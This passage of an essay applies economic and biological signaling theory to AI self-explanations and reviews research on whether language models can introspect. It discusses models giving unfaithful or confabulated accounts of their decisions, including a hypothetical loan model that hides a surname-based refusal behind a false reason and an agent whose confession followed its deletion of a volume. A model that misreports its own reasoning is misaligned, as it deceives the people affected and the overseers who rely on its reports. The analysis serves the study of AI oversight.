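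In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether any text at all raises confidence, using two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, as judges in place of human readers. They compared real explanations of an electricity forecast with placebo text that had no useful content, and they attribute the rise in confidence to the presence of text rather than to what it said. The result may matter to a company that uses one model to review another's explanations, but it isn't evidence about people. Even for the models, the result is mixed. When estimating how far off a forecast was, judges that already had the underlying data became only slightly more confident when they also got an explanation, and the increase was not significant.

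### Trust in an answer and belief in a motive

These experiments mostly test whether people can tell that an answer is wrong, which a reader can do without learning why the model gave it. Fok and Weld can therefore ignore whether the explanation is faithful, but the loan applicant and the engineer whose agent deleted a volume want to know what caused the decision.

Some of the experiments come closer to that question. Participants in the JEE study said whether an explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Fernandes and colleagues asked whether the reasoning matched the model's final answer, and people rated the match at 80.6 out of 100 for full traces and 76.9 for summaries. But reasoning can match an answer without having produced it. Neither research team knew what had actually caused the model's answers, so neither could score people's beliefs as right or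 wrong.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), which reports the JEE experiment, also describes a more direct study by Sharma and colleagues. According to the paper, participants who saw responses in isolation rated those with unfaithful explanations as no less trustworthy than those with genuine ones. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's point that people can't judge faithfulness by reading. However, the study measured how much people trusted a response, which is not quite the same as whether they believed its account of the cause.

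In one task, Lukassen and colleagues tested the judges' understanding of causes by asking them to predict how the forecast would change if its inputs changed. The explanations did not make the judges more accurate at this, although the judges were again models. A language model had written the explanations about a separate forecasting program, so they were not self-explanations.

To test belief in a model's stated motive, an experimenter needs cases where the cause is known, such as the planted instruction to avoid Einstein. Readers could see a list of great scientists that omits Einstein, with an explanation that either admits the instruction or gives another reason, and then say whether they believe the explanation. The shares of true and false explanations they believe would give a d′ for motives, as the JEE figures did for answers. A second group could also see the list the model produces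 without the instruction. If Fok and Weld's claim extends to motives, people who see only the explanation should do little better than chance, and the second list should help them far more than a longer explanation would.

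## What makes a signal honest

The seller of a used car knows more about it than the buyer and has a reason to exaggerate its quality. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) explains the economist George Akerlof's result that this can ruin a market. Suppose half the cars for sale are good and half are bad. Buyers would pay $6,000 for a good one and $5,000 for a bad one, but can't tell them apart, so they offer at most the average, $5,500. If owners of good cars won't sell for less than $5,700, they leave the market and only bad cars remain.

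A guarantee can make the market work again, even though buyers still can't inspect the cars. Suppose a major repair costs $2,000, and good cars need one 5% of the time and bad cars 60% of the time. Promising to pay for it costs the owner of a good car $100 on average and the owner of a bad car $1,200. If buyers pay $1,000 more for a car with a guarantee, only owners of good cars will offer one, so buyers can correctly infer that a car with a guarantee is good.

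The same reasoning gives a general condition. Let B be what being believed is worth to a sender, c_F the cost of the signal to a sender who has the hidden quality, and c_U its cost to a sender who lacks it. (For a self-explanation, the quality is being faithful, so F stands for faithful and U for unfaithful.) A sender with the quality gains B − c_F by signaling, and does so if this is at least zero. A sender without it gains B − c_U, and stays silent if this is at most zero. The signal therefore separates the two when:

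c_F ≤ B ≤ c_U

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) analyzes a case in which employers can't observe how productive applicants are. Some applicants produce 2 units of value and others produce 1. Education doesn't change what they produce, but reaching education level y costs the less productive applicants y and the more productive ones y/2, perhaps because they find studying easier. Employers pay 2 to anyone who reaches a required level and 1 to everyone else, so being believed to be more productive raises an applicant's pay by 1. The table shows what each group would keep after subtracting the cost of the required education, compared with the 1 they get without it.

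| Education required | More productive applicants keep | Less productive applicants keep | Who gets educated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 | Everyone |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 | Only the more productive |
| 2.5 | 0.75 | −0.5 | Nobody |

Education separates the groups whenever the required level is between 1 and 2. Employers who believe educated applicants are more productive will then see this confirmed in their new hires. If the required level were 0.8, their experience would contradict the belief, and they would stop paying extra for education. This feedback matters for self-explanations because a reader who never learns the real cause of an answer can keep trusting a worthless signal.

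Real signals rarely separate senders perfectly. If every sender with the quality signals, and a fifth of those without it also signal because they can do so for less than B, the signal has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5. If everyone signals, the ratio is 1.

### The price of fluent text

A model writes a 150-word explanation in about 200 tokens, and each token takes roughly the same amount of computation whether or not the explanation is faithful. The costs of producing a faithful explanation (c_F) and an unfaithful one (c_U) are therefore practically equal. If generating the text costs a tenth of a cent and being believed is worth 10 cents, both kinds of explanation yield a gain of 9.9 cents, so a reader should expect to see both. Fluency has a likelihood ratio of about 1 as evidence that an explanation is faithful. So do length, technical vocabulary and a confident tone, if the model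 can produce them as easily for an unfaithful explanation.

Readers may still respond to detailed prose as though it took effort to write. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024) discuss written apologies between people in *Undermining Mental Proof*. A detailed apology takes thought, which is some evidence that the writer understands the harm and values the relationship. If an AI system writes it, careless and remorseful people can send the same text with the same effort, so the apology no longer distinguishes them. Wojtowicz and DeDeo add that a signal keeps some of its value if AI only halves the effort for everyone, because careless people still need more effort than remorseful ones.

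Their argument is about people who use AI, but it also applies to the PocketOS agent's confession. A long, specific list of failures from an engineer would suggest that the engineer had spent an uncomfortable hour going over what went wrong. The agent could generate such a list in seconds, whether or not the listed failures had caused the deletion.

The used-car problem can also arise between AI companies. If customers can't distinguish faithful explanations from merely plausible ones, a company that spends money making its explanations faithful can't charge more for them. Its competitors can instead spend their money making their explanations more pleasant to read.

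### Why honesty need not be expensive

Biologists face the same puzzle in explaining why animals trust signals they can't check. A peahen can't inspect a peacock's health directly, but she can see his train. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle, which holds that such signals are reliable because they burden the animal that produces them. A peacock that survives with an enormous train must be in good condition.

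Alan Grafen's 1990 model seemed to give this a mathematical basis. In its main example, a male's fitness is his reproductive success multiplied by his chance of survival, qᵃ, where q is his quality (between 0 and 1) and a is how much he advertises. One more unit of advertising multiplies his chance of survival by q. If that unit also multiplies his reproductive success by 1.6, a male with a quality of 0.7 gains, since 0.7 × 1.6 is 1.12. A male with a quality of 0.5 loses, since 0.5 × 1.6 is 0.8, so the weaker male does better to advertise less.

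Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, argue that biologists, including Grafen, drew the wrong lesson from this model. In their view, the signal is honest because the weaker male would lose more by exaggerating than he would gain. What the stronger male gives up to signal is irrelevant to their argument. They hold that signals are honest when senders of different quality face different trade-offs, where a trade-off means that a sender can get more of one thing only by giving up some of another.

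The separating condition above sets an upper limit on c_F but no lower one, so an honest signal can be free or even beneficial to send. With B at 10 and c_U at 12, the signal separates senders whether c_F is 9, 0 or −3. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) proves a much more general version of this result, in which signal strength varies continuously. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) reports an experiment with people in which honesty depended on the cost of cheating.

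Part of this dispute is about labels. Some biologists who defend "costly signalling" also say that the cost of faking is what matters, and Spence required only that costs differ between signallers. But the label can suggest that a costly signal must be honest. Some plovers put themselves in danger by pretending to have a broken wing to lure predators away from their nests, and the signal is still deceptive. An edible butterfly can copy even an elaborate wing pattern from a toxic one if the pattern costs both species the same.

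A reasoning model may take ten minutes and several dollars' worth of computation to produce an explanation. That expense is evidence that the explanation is faithful only if an unfaithful one would have cost more.

### Signals that the quality itself produces

Some signals seem impossible to fake. A red deer's roar depends on the length of its vocal tract, so a small stag may be unable to sound like a large one. Biologists call such a signal an index. (Spence used the word differently, for characteristics an applicant can't change, such as age.) Számadó and colleagues are cautious about supposed indices, because it is hard to tell whether an animal can't fake a signal or just wouldn't benefit from faking it. They also think the physical constraint itself needs an evolutionary explanation.

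A model's activations are the closest thing it has to an index of its process, because the process consists of computing them. Its explanation is not an index, since the model can output "I relied on his chest pain" no matter what it relied on. A reasoning trace is somewhere in between. If a model can multiply two long numbers only by writing out the steps, a correct trace is good evidence that it went through them. A trace that weighs up a loan application is not good evidence of how the model decided, because it might have reached the same decision without the trace.

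Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe a related way to show knowledge, by doing something that would be very hard without it. An examiner who asks unexpected questions can learn more than one who reads a prepared statement, because the statement's author chose what it would cover. A model could similarly show knowledge of its own process by predicting its answers to cases someone else picks. But an outsider who had studied the model might predict them too, so success would show self-knowledge only if the model did better than the outsider.

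### When sender and receiver want the same thing

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver can't verify it. Cheap talk can still be informative. Someone who tells a friend which train to catch has no reason to lie, and the friend knows this.

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that when the interests of a sender and receiver partly overlap, the sender reports only a range that contains the truth. The sender conveys more information when their preferences are closer.

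In a simple version of their model, a mechanic knows the probability that a repair will work, and every value from 0 to 100% is equally common. The customer wants an accurate estimate, while the mechanic wants the customer's estimate to be 10 points too high. Exact figures would be useless, because the mechanic would add 10 points, the customer would learn to subtract them, and the mechanic would then add more. But the mechanic can say "unlikely" below 30% and "likely" above it. A customer who hears these words will estimate 15% or 65%, the midpoints of the two ranges. At exactly 30%, the mechanic wants the customer to believe 40%, which is equally far from 15% and 65%, so the mechanic gains nothing by moving the boundary. This assumes both want to minimize the square of the error. If the mechanic wanted the estimate to be only 5 points too high, three ranges would be possible. If the mechanic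 wanted it to be 25 or more points too high, nothing the mechanic said would be informative.

The customer can interpret "likely" correctly only if they know which way the mechanic is biased and by how much. As Goldman's discussion of bias showed, a user rarely knows this about a model. Shared interests also don't help if the sender lacks the information. A well-meaning friend who has misread the timetable will still send you to the wrong platform.

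### Claims that someone can check

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) considers a salesman who may withhold facts about a product but can't misstate them, for instance because the law forbids it. Suppose quality runs from 1 to 5, with every level equally common. If nobody disclosed it, buyers would assume the average, 3, so sellers of 4s and 5s would gain by disclosing. Buyers would then expect the silent sellers to average 2, which gives sellers of 3s a reason to disclose, and after them sellers of 2s. In the end only sellers of 1s stay silent. A buyer who assumes the worst about anything withheld therefore learns the quality of every product, if disclosure is free and the buyer notices when something is missing. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) developed the same approach.

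Self-explanations usually fail these requirements. A model can misstate why it acted, and the reader may not notice what it leaves out, such as the source of the access key in the PocketOS confession. The argument applies better when a customer asks an AI company for the trace behind a harmful action, because the customer can see that the company has refused. The refusal is still weaker evidence than a car seller's silence, since the company may be protecting its technology from competitors.

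Most communication falls between cheap talk and claims that nobody can misstate. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) treats these as the ends of a scale, along which the cost of lying rises from nothing to prohibitive. Lying can be costly because, for example, someone may check the claim later, as in a tax audit. When the cost is moderate, senders exaggerate and receivers discount what they hear. As the cost rises, messages come closer to the truth.

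The prospect of a later check can supply the difference in cost that text alone lacks. Suppose a false account has a probability p of being exposed, and exposure brings a penalty L. If writing costs almost nothing, the separating condition becomes:

B ≤ p × L

If B is 10 and the chance of exposure is 25%, a penalty of 40 is enough. The penalty must rise to 1,000 if the chance falls to 1%, and no penalty is large enough if nobody can ever check.

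Spence pointed out that job applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for reliability, so the cost of education has to make their signals credible instead. An AI model, by contrast, may write millions of explanations a day, and its developer has a reputation to lose. But false explanations damage that reputation only if someone exposes them and connects them to one another.

### A sender without a payoff

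All of this assumes a sender that gains something by being believed. It's unclear whether a language model wants anything, and it doesn't pay for the computation it uses.

Signaling theory can still apply if an AI model doesn't calculate what to signal, since butterflies don't either. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, which is mainly about how AI companies signal good intentions, Rosenstock (2023) points out that selection can take the place of strategy. Whichever way of signaling brings higher rewards becomes more common, without any reasoning by the senders. A signal can therefore mislead even if nobody intended it to.

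For a model, training takes the place of selection. A grader, either a person or another model, scores the outputs, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. B is the extra score for an explanation the grader believes, and L is the score lost when the grader catches a false one. Graders that reward convincing explanations without knowing the real causes will give faithful and unfaithful ones the same score.

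Lecture notes on cheap talk from MIT OpenCourseWare show that when a sender's payoff depends only on how the receiver responds, and not on what is true, its messages can be informative only if every message it uses yields the same payoff. In training, for the model's explanations to be informative, graders who can't check causes would have to score "I can't tell why I did that" as highly as a confident reason. If they prefer the confident reason, training will push the model toward giving one every time.

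The analogy fails in other ways too. Spence's applicants differ from one another, whereas a single model can explain itself faithfully in one conversation and unfaithfully in the next, so a reader can't classify the model just once. Selection in nature also never stops, but a user who catches a false explanation after training has ended doesn't change the model unless the developer uses the case in further training. Developers can also choose what their graders reward, while peahens can't choose which traits they prefer.

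### Sincere but wrong

"Honest" can mean sincere, where a speaker says what they believe, or accurate, where what they say is true. People talking about what they had for lunch are usually both, because they know what they had. A speaker who lacks the information can be sincere but inaccurate.

A sincere explanation can be worthless as evidence. A model might have no information about why it diagnosed heart disease in the 67-year-old. Asked for the reason, it would confabulate, giving the most plausible-sounding one, his chest pain. This isn't a lie, because it contradicts nothing the model has stored about its own process, and the model may be sincere, if models can be sincere at all. But it would have given the same explanation whether the pain or the patient's age had decided the diagnosis, so the likelihood ratio between those two causes is 1, and the explanation doesn't help a reader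 tell which one it was.

A model that makes up plausible explanations will sometimes be right. Suppose it always gives chest pain as the deciding factor in a certain kind of diagnosis. If chest pain does decide 60% of those diagnoses, the explanation will be accurate 60% of the time, but a reader who already knew that figure learns nothing from the explanation.

Penalties also affect a confabulator differently from a liar. With the earlier numbers, where B is 10, the chance of exposure is 25% and the penalty is 40, a liar knows that its account is false and faces an expected penalty of 10, which cancels the gain. A confabulator that is right 60% of the time faces an expected penalty of only 0.4 × 10, or 4, so it still gains 6 on average by guessing. If admitting ignorance gains nothing, the penalty would have to rise from 40 to 100 to remove the expected gain from guessing. Even then, the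 model would only learn to write "I don't know", which would be an improvement, but no penalty can make it report a cause it has no information about.

Insincere explanations can also be accurate. A model trained to agree with its users may confirm a suspicion that happens to be correct. Someone who wants to know what caused an answer needs an accurate explanation, and sincerity helps only if the model has accurate information about the cause.

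### Four conditions for an honest self-explanation

An honest signal, in the sense used here, is one that reliably goes with the quality it is taken to show. For a self-explanation, the argument so far suggests four conditions:

1. The model has access to information about what produced its answer.
2. The explanation depends causally on that process, so that a different cause would have led to a different explanation.
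3. Training does not reward a false account over a true one.
4. False accounts run some risk of being found out.

For a model's explanation to be an honest signal, the model needs access to information about what caused its answer, because without it the model would be confabulating. Access alone isn't enough, since a model might have this information in its activations and still write a stock reason.

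An explanation must also depend on the process it describes if it is to stay accurate when that process changes. Researchers could discover that a model relies heavily on age when making diagnoses and train it to say so. Its explanations would then often be accurate without drawing on the computation behind each answer, but they would become false if later training changed how it made diagnoses. Dependence also requires access, because an explanation can't depend on information that never reaches it.

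An explanation can depend on the real causes of a decision and still be dishonest, because a competent liar's account also depends on the truth. A model might write "low income" whenever a surname drove a refusal, and "short credit history" whenever low income did. Its explanations would follow the real causes perfectly, and every one would be false. Anyone who knew the code could work out the real causes, but the applicant would be deceived.

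The training condition addresses this problem, though a single explanation can be honest without it, for example if a reward for false accounts has not yet had much effect on the model. The condition is necessary for honesty to last, since continued training will tend to favor whatever earns more reward. It is not sufficient, because a confabulating model would still have no self-knowledge to report, even if its training never rewarded a false account over a true one.

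A signal can be honest without any risk of exposure. A thermometer can be accurate even if nobody has compared it with another one, but the person reading it needs a reason to think it works, which normally comes from someone having checked it. Detection gives people the same kind of reason to trust self-explanations. It also supports the training condition, because graders can penalize only the false accounts they catch. But detection alone can't make a model accurate, as the confabulator's penalties showed.

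No single condition is sufficient. The first three together come close, as long as readers' understanding of the explanation matches the cause. Without the fourth, readers would have little reason to believe that the other three hold.

The conditions will hold in some cases and not in others, so some explanations deserve more weight than others. Suppose the applicant's surname caused one in ten of the refusals made by a bank's model, and low income caused the rest. When the surname was the cause, the model's explanation names it half the time and otherwise gives "low income". When income was the cause, the explanation wrongly names the surname 1% of the time. An explanation of "low income" has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 ÷ 0.5, or about 2, and raises the probability that income was the cause from 90% to about 95%. An explanation that names the surname has a ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.01, or 50, and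 raises the probability that the surname was the cause from 10% to about 85%.

A model's admission that it broke the rules is much stronger evidence than a claim that it followed them, because the model rarely writes such an admission when it is false. But this doesn't apply when an angry user has prompted the model to blame itself. In that case, a claim that it followed the rules could be more informative.

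## Whether a model has access to its own workings

A model's explanation can be an honest signal only if the model has some information about what produced its answer. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that it has none:

1. A self-explanation is a new run of text prediction.
2. To report what produced the answer, the new run would need information about the earlier one, such as the activations involved in it.
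3. The new run has no access to that information.

If a model has no access to its own workings, its explanation of itself could match the real cause only by coincidence. According to Sarkar, asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt doesn't help. The request may change the answer, but the explanation still has no connection to the mechanism behind it. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they describe, and suggests that chatbots show a disclaimer before offering one.

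The argument depends on the third premise, which Sarkar mostly assumes rather than defends. Sarkar says that a model can't reflect information about its earlier run if that information is inaccessible, but whether it is inaccessible depends on how these models work.

### What a transformer keeps

Most of today's chatbots run on transformers, models that pass every token through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the token's activations, partly through attention, which fetches information from the activations of earlier tokens. The software usually stores what attention needs from those earlier tokens to avoid computing it again.

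A token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so a later "why?" doesn't change them. When a model starts to explain why it diagnosed heart disease in the 67-year-old, its attention can therefore reach intermediate results from the computation that led to the diagnosis, as well as the words of the record and the diagnosis. This makes Sarkar's third premise false as a general claim about transformers.

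This access has limits. Attention in the 50th layer can read only what earlier tokens' activations held when they entered that layer. If a 60-layer model needed 55 layers to reach a result, the next token can read that result only in the last five layers, which leaves few layers to put it into words. A product may also remove the reasoning trace between turns, as happens by default with OpenAI's older models. The model then processes its answer again without the trace and no longer has access to the intermediate results in it.

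Even when a model has access to information about its own workings, it may not use that information to explain itself. It learned to write explanations largely from text by people, who had no access to a transformer's activations. It can imitate those explanations well without using any information about its own workings.

### People who name the wrong cause

People's explanations of themselves can fail in a similar way. In *Telling more than we can know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

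Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe what caused their choices and instead name a cause that seems likely. As evidence, they pointed out that outsiders who only hear about a situation tend to give the same reasons as the people in it. A stranger could have given the same reasons as the shoppers, even though the shoppers had seen the stockings, made the choice and felt sure of their reasons.

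Humans confabulate too, but that doesn't make a model's explanation any more reliable, though some people take it as a defense of language models. It does suggest testing whether a model can report anything about its own process that an outsider couldn't work out from the same text.

### A sum done one way and explained another

A simple addition shows how a model can fail this test. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, added 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One path estimated the sum at somewhere near 92. The other worked out that the last digit was 5, since 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95.

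When the researchers asked how it had got this answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Anyone who knows that method could have written the same explanation without seeing the model's activations. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn to do them internally without such a guide, so it developed its own method.

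The explanation works as a justification, because a reader can follow the steps and confirm that the answer is 95, but it is mostly wrong as a report of how the model got there. The intermediate results were in the activations, where attention could in principle have reached them, so the information was not missing, contrary to what Sarkar's argument would imply. The model seems to have lacked either a way to turn those results into an explanation or a reason to do so. This is only one example, and the tracing method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even on short prompts.

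### Telling access from good guesswork

Researchers say a model has privileged access to a fact about itself if it can learn the fact in a way that outsiders can't. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, compare this to hunger, which a person can feel but others have to infer from behavior. Under their strict definition, the model can reliably recover the fact because its internal states contain it, but someone who sees only the model's input and output can't.

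An accurate self-report can fail to meet this definition. One study found that a model could tell whether its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens, was high or low. But Aoki and colleagues describe a later study in which a model generally reported a high temperature when asked to write a "crazy" sentence, whatever the real setting, and a low one after writing a factual sentence. The model was judging its own writing style, and a different model could guess the temperature just as well from the prompt and the sentence.

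Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict how they would respond to hypothetical prompts, and each model predicted itself better than a second model trained on the first model's behavior did. This suggests privileged access, but a model could also succeed by computing its response internally and describing the result, which would reveal what it would answer but not why. The advantage could also come from similarity, since other researchers found that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and a model is most similar to itself.

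### Planting a concept in the activations

To find out whether a model can report an internal state, an experimenter needs to know what the state is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, solved this problem by creating the state. Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it was about to discuss a word such as "dust", then subtracted its average activations for other words. The result was a pattern of numbers that roughly represented dust. Lindsey added this pattern to the model's activations while it answered a question about whether it noticed an injected thought. The text was the same with or without the injection, so the model couldn't learn the answer by reading it.

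A trial counted as a success only if the model coherently reported an injected thought and named the right concept. It also had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the concept from its own output. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength of injection. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

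At these rates, a positive report is informative, but a denial provides very little evidence. Seeing no false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Even at 3%, a positive report would be about 7 times as likely with an injection as without one. If we count all the failures as denials, a denial is about 0.8 times as likely with an injection as without one, which would lower a reader's probability of an injection only from 50% to 44%.

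Performance also depended on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, Opus 4.1 said yes in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% without one. Only two of the 50 answers with an injection suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best of the models tested, and newer models may do better. Among the other models, though, the more capable ones did not consistently do better.

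Another of Lindsey's experiments tests the objection to Sarkar more directly. The model read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model normally called it an accident. Lindsey then repeated the trial, but added the activation pattern for "bread" to the model's activations for the earlier sentence. This time the model often accepted "bread" as intentional. Adding the pattern after the word didn't have this effect. The model was therefore using stored results from before the answer to judge whether it had intended the answer.

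This is good evidence that a model can use the information Sarkar thought was inaccessible to it. But after accepting "bread", the model made up a reason for thinking of the word, then backed away from this reason because it was so odd. In a second published example, with a different word, the made-up reason was more plausible and the model stated it with confidence. Stored activations helped the model judge whether it had meant to say the word, but it still confabulated its explanation of why.

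### Noticing that something is odd

A model may detect an injection without identifying what was injected. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large models that anyone can download, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of the trials with usable answers. But it named the right concept no more than 13.9% of the time at any layer.

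Of the 4,733 wrong concepts that Qwen named, 3,542 (about 75%) were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things. If the models had partly read the injected concept, these guesses should have been related to it, such as "water" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened and then guess what it was. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who may notice a real effect and then make up its cause.

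On this view, correct answers come from a side effect of the injection. Adding the dust pattern makes a model more likely to write about dust, so once it has written that it notices a thought, "dust" is a likely next word. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the model began its reply, the model named the right concept far less often.

The injection can also make a model say yes to things that aren't true. In one setting that worked well for detection, Qwen claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, and agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than the rate at which it detected real injections in the same setting, so a tendency to say yes doesn't explain the whole result, but it does mean that the 54% figure overstates how much the model noticed.

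### Reporting what drives a choice

Detecting an injected concept is far from explaining a decision. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, came closer by giving models a known way of making choices. They trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for instance, was shopping for a condo. Each character had five hidden weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options, and chose the option with the higher value of:

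score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

Here each *a* is the value of one attribute, rescaled to a common range, and each *w* is its weight. Suppose two condos differ only in ceiling height and natural light, which have weights of −60 and 30. A condo with values of 0.9 for height and 0.8 for light scores −54 + 24, or −30. One with values of 0.2 and 0.1 scores −12 + 3, or −9, so Macbeth chooses the condo with the lower ceiling and less light. The researchers chose the weights at random so that choices like this couldn't be predicted from common sense.

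The models saw 50 choices per character but never the weights. In separate conversations, where they couldn't look back at any choices, they stated how heavily they weighed each attribute. Plunkett and colleagues compared these reports with the weights inferred from the models' new choices. The table shows the correlations, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

| Model's training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
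|---|---|---|
| No training on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Further training on reporting weights for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that a model without the training couldn't guess the weights. The second shows that learning to make the choices also gave the models some ability to report the weights, though a correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation unexplained. After practice in reporting, the models came close to the best result that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people, about 0.80. That result suggests people can sometimes report accurately what drives their choices, despite the findings of the stockings study.

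Training also improved the models' reports of preferences they already had, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. This is weaker evidence of access, because those preferences weren't random and common sense could help a model guess them.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models used introspection. Training a model to avoid high ceilings might also have separately taught it to describe itself as avoiding them. That description could be accurate without depending on the process that makes the choices.

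### Answers available from the input

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, May 2026) challenged two other lines of evidence. One comes from experiments in which researchers sort sentences into two groups according to the activations they produce in a model. The researchers show the model some sentences with their group labels and ask it to label new ones. If it succeeds, it appears to be reading its own activations.

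Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the same task, using only the numerical codes for the input words before any layer of the model had processed them. The classifiers did as well as the model or better. When the researchers redefined the groups so they no longer matched any meaningful property of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would have reached by always choosing the more common label.

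The researchers found the same problem in a test of whether models can report a conflict between what they know and what a prompt tells them, for example that the capital of France is Rome. A classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome" did at least as well as the models. The models could therefore have relied on the words alone. The result doesn't prove that they did, but it means their success isn't evidence of privileged access to their own workings.

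That criticism doesn't apply to concept injection, where the input stays the same. To find out what the models were detecting, Singh and colleagues therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept but the researchers didn't change its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had passed a version of Lindsey's test, yet they often classified these prompts as injections. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third option, neither model reliably distinguished prompt manipulation from injection. Llama chose injection too often, and Qwen too often reported that nothing had happened.

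Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may only be sensitive to something irregular. They couldn't test the Claude models Lindsey had used, and they don't claim that models are incapable of introspection. But they want stronger evidence before anyone credits models with it, including evidence that a model represents facts about its internal states. Using those states isn't enough, because a model also uses its activations in tasks that nobody calls introspection, such as judging whether a film review is positive.

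Someone can decide whether to trust a self-explanation without settling this question. A smoke detector is useful although it represents nothing about itself. But if it responds equally to toast and to a house fire, its owner can't tell from the alarm which one is happening. The gaslight result suggests that a model's report of an injection has a similar weakness, since an odd prompt could also have caused it.

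Aoki and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested whether models can control their internal states. Earlier work had asked models to produce text that matched certain activations, which a model can do by choosing suitable words. Aoki and colleagues instead had four models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and scored their activations without revealing the scoring rule. Because the wording was fixed, the models could raise the score only by changing something internal. Any effects were small and inconsistent.

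### Tracing how a report comes about

By the fall of 2026, researchers had begun to trace how an injected pattern leads to a report. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues gave three small models a list of ten words and injected a concept at one word or at none. The model had to give the position of the injection or answer "none". The researchers read its answer from the first token, so the model couldn't pick up clues from its own reply.

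The models named the right position in 44% to 66% of the trials with an injection, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. They correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of the trials without one. These figures are averages, and some individual results were poor. When the researchers labeled the positions with digits in a random order, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "none" only 13% of the time. Each model was also tested on the 300 concepts it had located most accurately in earlier trials, so the figures don't show how well it would do with an arbitrary concept.

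Zou and colleagues then looked for the responsible attention heads, the small units that carry out attention in each layer. A group of 32 "gate" heads influenced whether the model reported an injection at all, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer helped determine which position it named. When the researchers replaced the gate heads' output with output from a run without an injection, the model became more likely to answer "none", even if the router heads still carried the location. Redirecting the router heads to another word tended to change the position the model reported, though less reliably in one of the three models.

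This is the clearest evidence so far of a causal route from an internal state to a report about it. Zou and colleagues reject Singh and colleagues' contrast between introspection and detecting anomalies. They count noticing an internal change as introspective access if the report depends on the change, doesn't go through the model's own output, and isn't just a direct translation of the change into words. They also found that when they wrote the concept into the list instead of injecting it, the models rarely named its position. But one odd word is a much milder manipulation than a prompt announcing an obsession, so this doesn't overturn the gaslight result.

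The gate heads also suggest why a model's denial is weak evidence, since information about an injection can be present without reaching the answer. Lederman and Mahowald saw signs of this in Qwen and Llama, where the middle layers often favored "yes" far more strongly after an injection, even in trials where the model answered "no". Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that detection was strongest when models answered as the assistant character that developers train them to play. Zou and colleagues describe their findings as showing that "no" is the default answer and that evidence of an injection suppresses it.

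In October, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* examined a question Plunkett and colleagues had left open, whether a model's accurate reports of its weights come from the same process as its choices. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on the choices of invented characters and tested it at different points in training. Early on, its choices matched the intended weights well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports barely matched its choices (0.25). Later, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

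During training, information about the preferences had moved to earlier layers. This fits the limit on attention described above, because a preference that appears only in late layers may appear too late to be used by the parts of the model that could put it into words. In a smaller model, training only the first 10 to 20 of its 40 layers produced more accurate reports than training all of them.

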